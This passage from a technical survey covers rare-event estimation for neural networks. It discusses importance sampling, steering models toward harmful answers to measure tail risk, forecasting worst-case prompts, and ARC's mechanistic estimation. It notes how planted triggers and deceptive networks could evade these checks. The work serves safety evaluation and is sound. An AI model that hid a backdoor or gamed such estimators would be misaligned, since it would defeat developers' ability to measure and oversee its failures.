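Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token becomes a model's top prediction on random text. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens for which this probability was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, based on 4.3 billion samples. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. Their importance sampling methods used gradients to find inputs that raise the token's score.

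Another method does not need to find any such input. It splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the token. This method was more accurate than direct sampling but generally less accurate than importance sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and gives an estimate of zero. It also reports that recombination tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

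Whether an underestimate or an overestimate is worse depends on how the estimate will be used. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate by $r-\ln r-1$, where $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and one that is ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has no finite score, so they first adjusted each method's outputs using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that remains finite at zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is. When both kinds of error counted roughly the same, their estimator did better than recombination on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

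### Rare outputs of language models

A chatbot chooses its words at random, so even a fixed prompt can produce rare outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They compared the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

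| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its residual stream that makes refusals less likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. If the two models differ too much, a few answers with very large weights will dominate the estimate. To keep the models similar, they mixed the unsafe model's token probabilities with the original's and could switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

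The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. The comparison left out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, so it gives little evidence about much smaller probabilities.

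Rewording a request could greatly change the estimate. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of $1.3\times10^{-7}$ of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but for one of 25 paraphrases the estimate was 0.28. A tiny probability on one prompt is therefore little evidence that the probability is also tiny on another prompt with the same meaning.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use the same reweighting to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, let the model write a new ending without steering it, and accept or reject the result so that unusual stories become more common.

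Another approach reaches a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use the fact that if $F_1, F_2,\dots,F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

$$\Pr[F_m] = \Pr[F_1]\,\Pr[F_2\mid F_1]\cdots\Pr[F_m\mid F_{m-1}] .$$

One of RareTrap's target events was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. For GPT-5.4, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers each had at least 3,706 tokens. RareTrap then varied the prompts behind those answers to make 1,000 new prompts whose answers were all at least that long. Of these answers, 13.1% reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is $0.1\times0.131$, or 1.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the estimate was 0.03%, using four stages and 3,700 answers. The method needs only the model's answers, not its weights.

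These figures apply to unusual prompts. RareTrap turns random vectors into strings of 40 tokens, using the token representations of a second model. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in use. The average estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four settings they checked, but they don't claim that the estimates are accurate for much smaller probabilities.

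### Forecasting from the largest observed values

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. For each prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour. They then predict the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts.

Let $Q(n)$ be the value that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of largest observations, suggests that for many distributions

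$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-b}$$

when $n$ is large, with constants $b$ and $c$. This becomes a straight line after taking logarithms again, and Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten largest elicitation probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose $Q(100)$ is 0.0001 and $Q(1{,}000)$ is 0.001. The negative logarithm of $Q$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so it is multiplied by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase in prompts has the same effect, $Q(10{,}000)$ is 0.0056, $Q(100{,}000)$ is 0.021 and $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$ is 0.054. A developer who tests a thousand prompts and finds that the worst one produces a harmful answer 0.1% of the time could expect the worst of a million prompts to produce one about 5% of the time.

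In tests on misuse of Claude models from 2024, forecasts made from 900 prompts for a deployment of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all combinations of test and deployment size. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts, instead of the largest values, was too low in 72%.

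All the prompts in a forecast came from the same distribution, so the tests do not cover users who change their behaviour. The method also assumes that the worst cases in deployment continue a trend already visible in the test. Cases caused by a planted trigger may not follow that trend. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain only ordinary cases, and the line through the ten largest values will describe only the trend among those cases.

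### From rare behaviour to disagreement

These methods measure how often a model does something. An explanation's error depends on a different event, which is that the original model $f$ and the simplified model $g$ differ by more than a tolerance $t$:

$$A = \{x : d(f(x), g(x)) > t\} .$$

For importance sampling over inputs, the weights $p(x)/q(x)$ stay the same because they depend only on the inputs. The search for a good $q$, however, should now look for inputs that increase $d$ rather than inputs that raise the score of a harmful output. This requires running both models and, for a gradient method, differentiating through both. One natural starting point is to favour inputs that produce unusually large values along the directions the explanation drops, or an unusually large reconstruction error.

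For random answers to a fixed prompt, one set of samples can serve both models. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if an answer $y$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two models' probabilities of a harmful answer is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p_f(y)-p_g(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)\right].$$

Here $q$ has to cover the harmful answers of both. A steered version of $f$ might rarely produce an answer that only $g$ gives.

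RareTrap could use $d$ as its measure of severity, and forecasting could use the largest values of $d$ in place of elicitation probabilities. Both methods need $d$ to vary gradually. If the models agree perfectly until the complete trigger phrase appears, RareTrap has no intermediate levels to pass through, and forecasting has no trend to extrapolate. A finer measure, such as the divergence between output probabilities, may detect weaker responses to part of the phrase, but a well-hidden trigger might not produce any.

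### Matching sampling by understanding the network

ARC is trying to estimate rare events without having to find an example of one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds on one input in a million and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. Then the probability of a catastrophe is

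$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6} = 10^{-18} .$$

Directly observing a disagreement that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions would take about $10^{18}$ samples. By ARC's count, estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million, but this gives only a very rough figure. A million samples have a 37% chance of containing no instance of a one-in-a-million condition, so the chance of seeing all three at least once is only 25%. If any condition is missed, the estimated product is zero. With 100 million samples per condition, the typical error of the product is about 17%, and the method still uses billions of times fewer samples than direct observation.

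The saving is valid only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose that when one condition holds, the other two also hold one time in a thousand. The true probability that all three hold is then $10^{-9}$, a billion times higher than the estimate. A test of all three conditions on 100 million inputs would probably contain no catastrophe, so it would not reveal the mistake.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture about how far such reasoning can go. Take a network $M$ with weights $\theta$ and random inputs $x$. Sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs gives an estimate of the average output whose expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of a single output. The principle says that for each network design there is an estimator $G$, and for each choice of weights an explanation $\pi$ no longer than the weights up to a constant factor, with three properties:

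1. $G$ takes no more time than sampling, up to a constant factor.
2. Its squared error is no larger: $\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$.
3. It is *mechanistic*, which means that it derives the estimate from the network's structure.

ARC has no formal definition of the third property but gives an example. Suppose the explanation suggests only that the average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator returns $100/2^n$, because it has no structural reason to extend the result to the other inputs. To return 1, it needs an explanation of why the output is always 1.

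The principle as stated has a loophole, because $\pi$ could contain the answer. ARC's final version gives the network a second input, $c$, and requires the estimator to do well on average over random values of $c$, since a short explanation cannot list the answers for all of them. Another version requires that an algorithm running alongside training can find the explanation in about the same time as training takes.

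Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare events. If an event has probability $10^{-9}$, a million runs give a typical error of $\sqrt{10^{-9}/10^6}$, or about $3\times10^{-8}$. This is about 30 times the probability, so an estimator could always return zero and still meet the standard. ARC expects that a method that matches sampling on every network would do much better on highly structured networks, including trained ones.

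ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which could be as large as the network, so they would not replace the short explanations discussed so far. But if the event is a disagreement between a network and a short explanation of it, such an estimator could in principle calculate how often the short explanation fails.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

The best-developed method of this kind is *cumulant propagation*, which tracks the whole distribution of activations from layer to layer instead of individual inputs. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. For instance, a third-order cumulant can capture a dependence among three neurons that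 doesn't appear in any pair of them.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply it to MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The calculation keeps all cumulants up to some order $K$ and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean zero, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each weight matrix $W$, update the cumulants exactly. The mean $\mu$ becomes $W\mu$, the covariance $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^\top$, and a third-order cumulant uses three copies of $W$.
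3. At each activation function, approximate the new cumulants from the old ones by a series, and discard terms beyond a certain order.
4. At the output, return the mean.

In step 3, a neuron whose input is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average ReLU output of

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) ,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard Gaussian density and its cumulative distribution. In the first layer of these networks, $\mu$ is 0 and $\sigma^2$ is about 2, so the average is about 0.56. Neurons in later layers receive weighted sums of many ReLU outputs, which are only approximately Gaussian. The higher cumulants correct for the difference.

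The approximation works because the covariance between two different neurons is usually small in a wide random network, of order $1/\sqrt n$ for width $n$. The discarded terms contain powers of this covariance, which shrink quickly, so they are tiny. A neuron's variance does not shrink with width, so the terms that involve the same neuron several times need separate, more exact treatment. Wu and colleagues found that the error otherwise stopped falling as the network grew wider. With this treatment, the mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$, so at $K=3$ doubling the width divides it by eight.

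Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and an $\varepsilon^2$ of at most order $1/n^2$. In their experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the fastest versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling at $K=4$. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

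The advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. With $K=3$, their method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities near $1.8\times10^{-6}$, which is 100 times smaller than one in 5,695. Direct sampling with the same computation would have only a 1% chance of producing such an event. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

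One experiment comes close to estimating an explanation's average error. Researchers used cumulants to calculate the average difference between a small "student" network and a larger "teacher", without running either on any input, and trained the student to reduce that difference. The teacher had width 16 and random weights, and the student had width 8. Training worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. However, the student does not explain how the teacher works, because it has its own weights.

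### Why trained networks are harder

High-order cumulants are small when a network's weights are random, but training can make particular ones large, and an estimator that discards them will then be wrong. For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let $x_3 = x_1x_2$. All three have mean zero and every pair is uncorrelated, just as if they were independent. But all three equal 1 with probability $1/4$, rather than the $1/8$ they would have if independent. This difference first appears in the third-order cumulant. A detector for a ten-token phrase could depend on a relationship among ten quantities, and keeping every tenth-order cumulant of even a narrow network would take far too much computation.

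ARC suspects that the estimator will need "advice" about which high-order cumulants to keep, updated at every training step. Wu and colleagues name trained networks and networks with adversarially chosen weights as key challenges. ARC has reported substantial progress on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, but not a complete solution.

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks for testing such methods, with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family reads a sequence of random numbers and has to give the position of the second largest. The results for three of them show how quickly the problem becomes difficult:

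| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions in which the network is linear. The network can make mistakes in only two of them, where two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. A short calculation gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the accuracy as precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

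The 432-parameter network has too many regions for this. ARC worked out what several of the 16 hidden neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number up to the previous step, and others compute the largest number with one position left out. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that gets 99% of sequences right. But most of the trained network's neurons have denser connections, which ARC could not match to the handmade design, and ARC did not account for the errors in its approximations. The explanation is informative, but it does not give a good estimate of the accuracy.

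Sampling with 10,000 runs estimates this network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC published the network as a challenge and said matching sampling on it would be a major research breakthrough. Large language models have billions of times more parameters than the networks where this method has matched sampling.

### An accurate estimate and a proved bound

The three one-in-a-million conditions also show how an estimate differs from a bound. The chance that all three hold cannot exceed the chance that each one holds on its own, so it is at most $10^{-6}$, however the conditions are related. The estimate of $10^{-18}$ is a trillion times lower. It is correct if the conditions are independent, but without a proof of independence it is not a proven bound.

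Even Wu and colleagues' theorem bounds the squared error only on average over random weights, not for a particular network. This means at most 1% of random networks have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but we can't tell from the theorem whether a given network is among them.

ARC is also willing to use explanations that nobody can check. For example, an explanation might include the claim that training happened to select weights with an unusually high average output. The algorithm that tracked training can detect this, but the estimator has to use the claim without checking it. ARC considers this acceptable because it wants to guarantee average accuracy over the randomness of training. ARC notes that allowing enough time to verify explanations could multiply the running time by the number of parameters, which would be impractical for a large model.

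One argument for accepting estimates is that the alternatives are weak. For deep networks, the compact proofs and layer-by-layer bounds described earlier often become too loose to use. Direct sampling gives a valid limit but cannot measure very small probabilities. If a developer needs to know whether a failure will occur once a year or a thousand times a day, an estimate within a factor of ten is more useful than a proved limit of 100%. People also already rely on sampling, which doesn't prove anything with certainty.

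In plain random sampling, the analyst controls the draws, so the $3/n$ limit holds with 95% confidence for any network, even one designed to deceive. By contrast, the error of a mechanistic estimate, or of importance sampling with a poorly chosen $q$, depends on the network. If the network violates the method's assumptions, the estimate can be wrong every time, and repeating the calculation will not reveal the error.

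An estimate is most credible when the method has correctly predicted known rates on similar networks. An analyst can test the method by planting disagreements of known frequency, including some that depend on several conditions at once, and checking whether it recovers their rates. The report on the real model should give the estimate and its assumptions alongside the limit from direct sampling. If three million random inputs show no disagreement and the estimate is $10^{-12}$, the sample supports only a rate below one in a million, and the lower figure depends on the method's assumptions.
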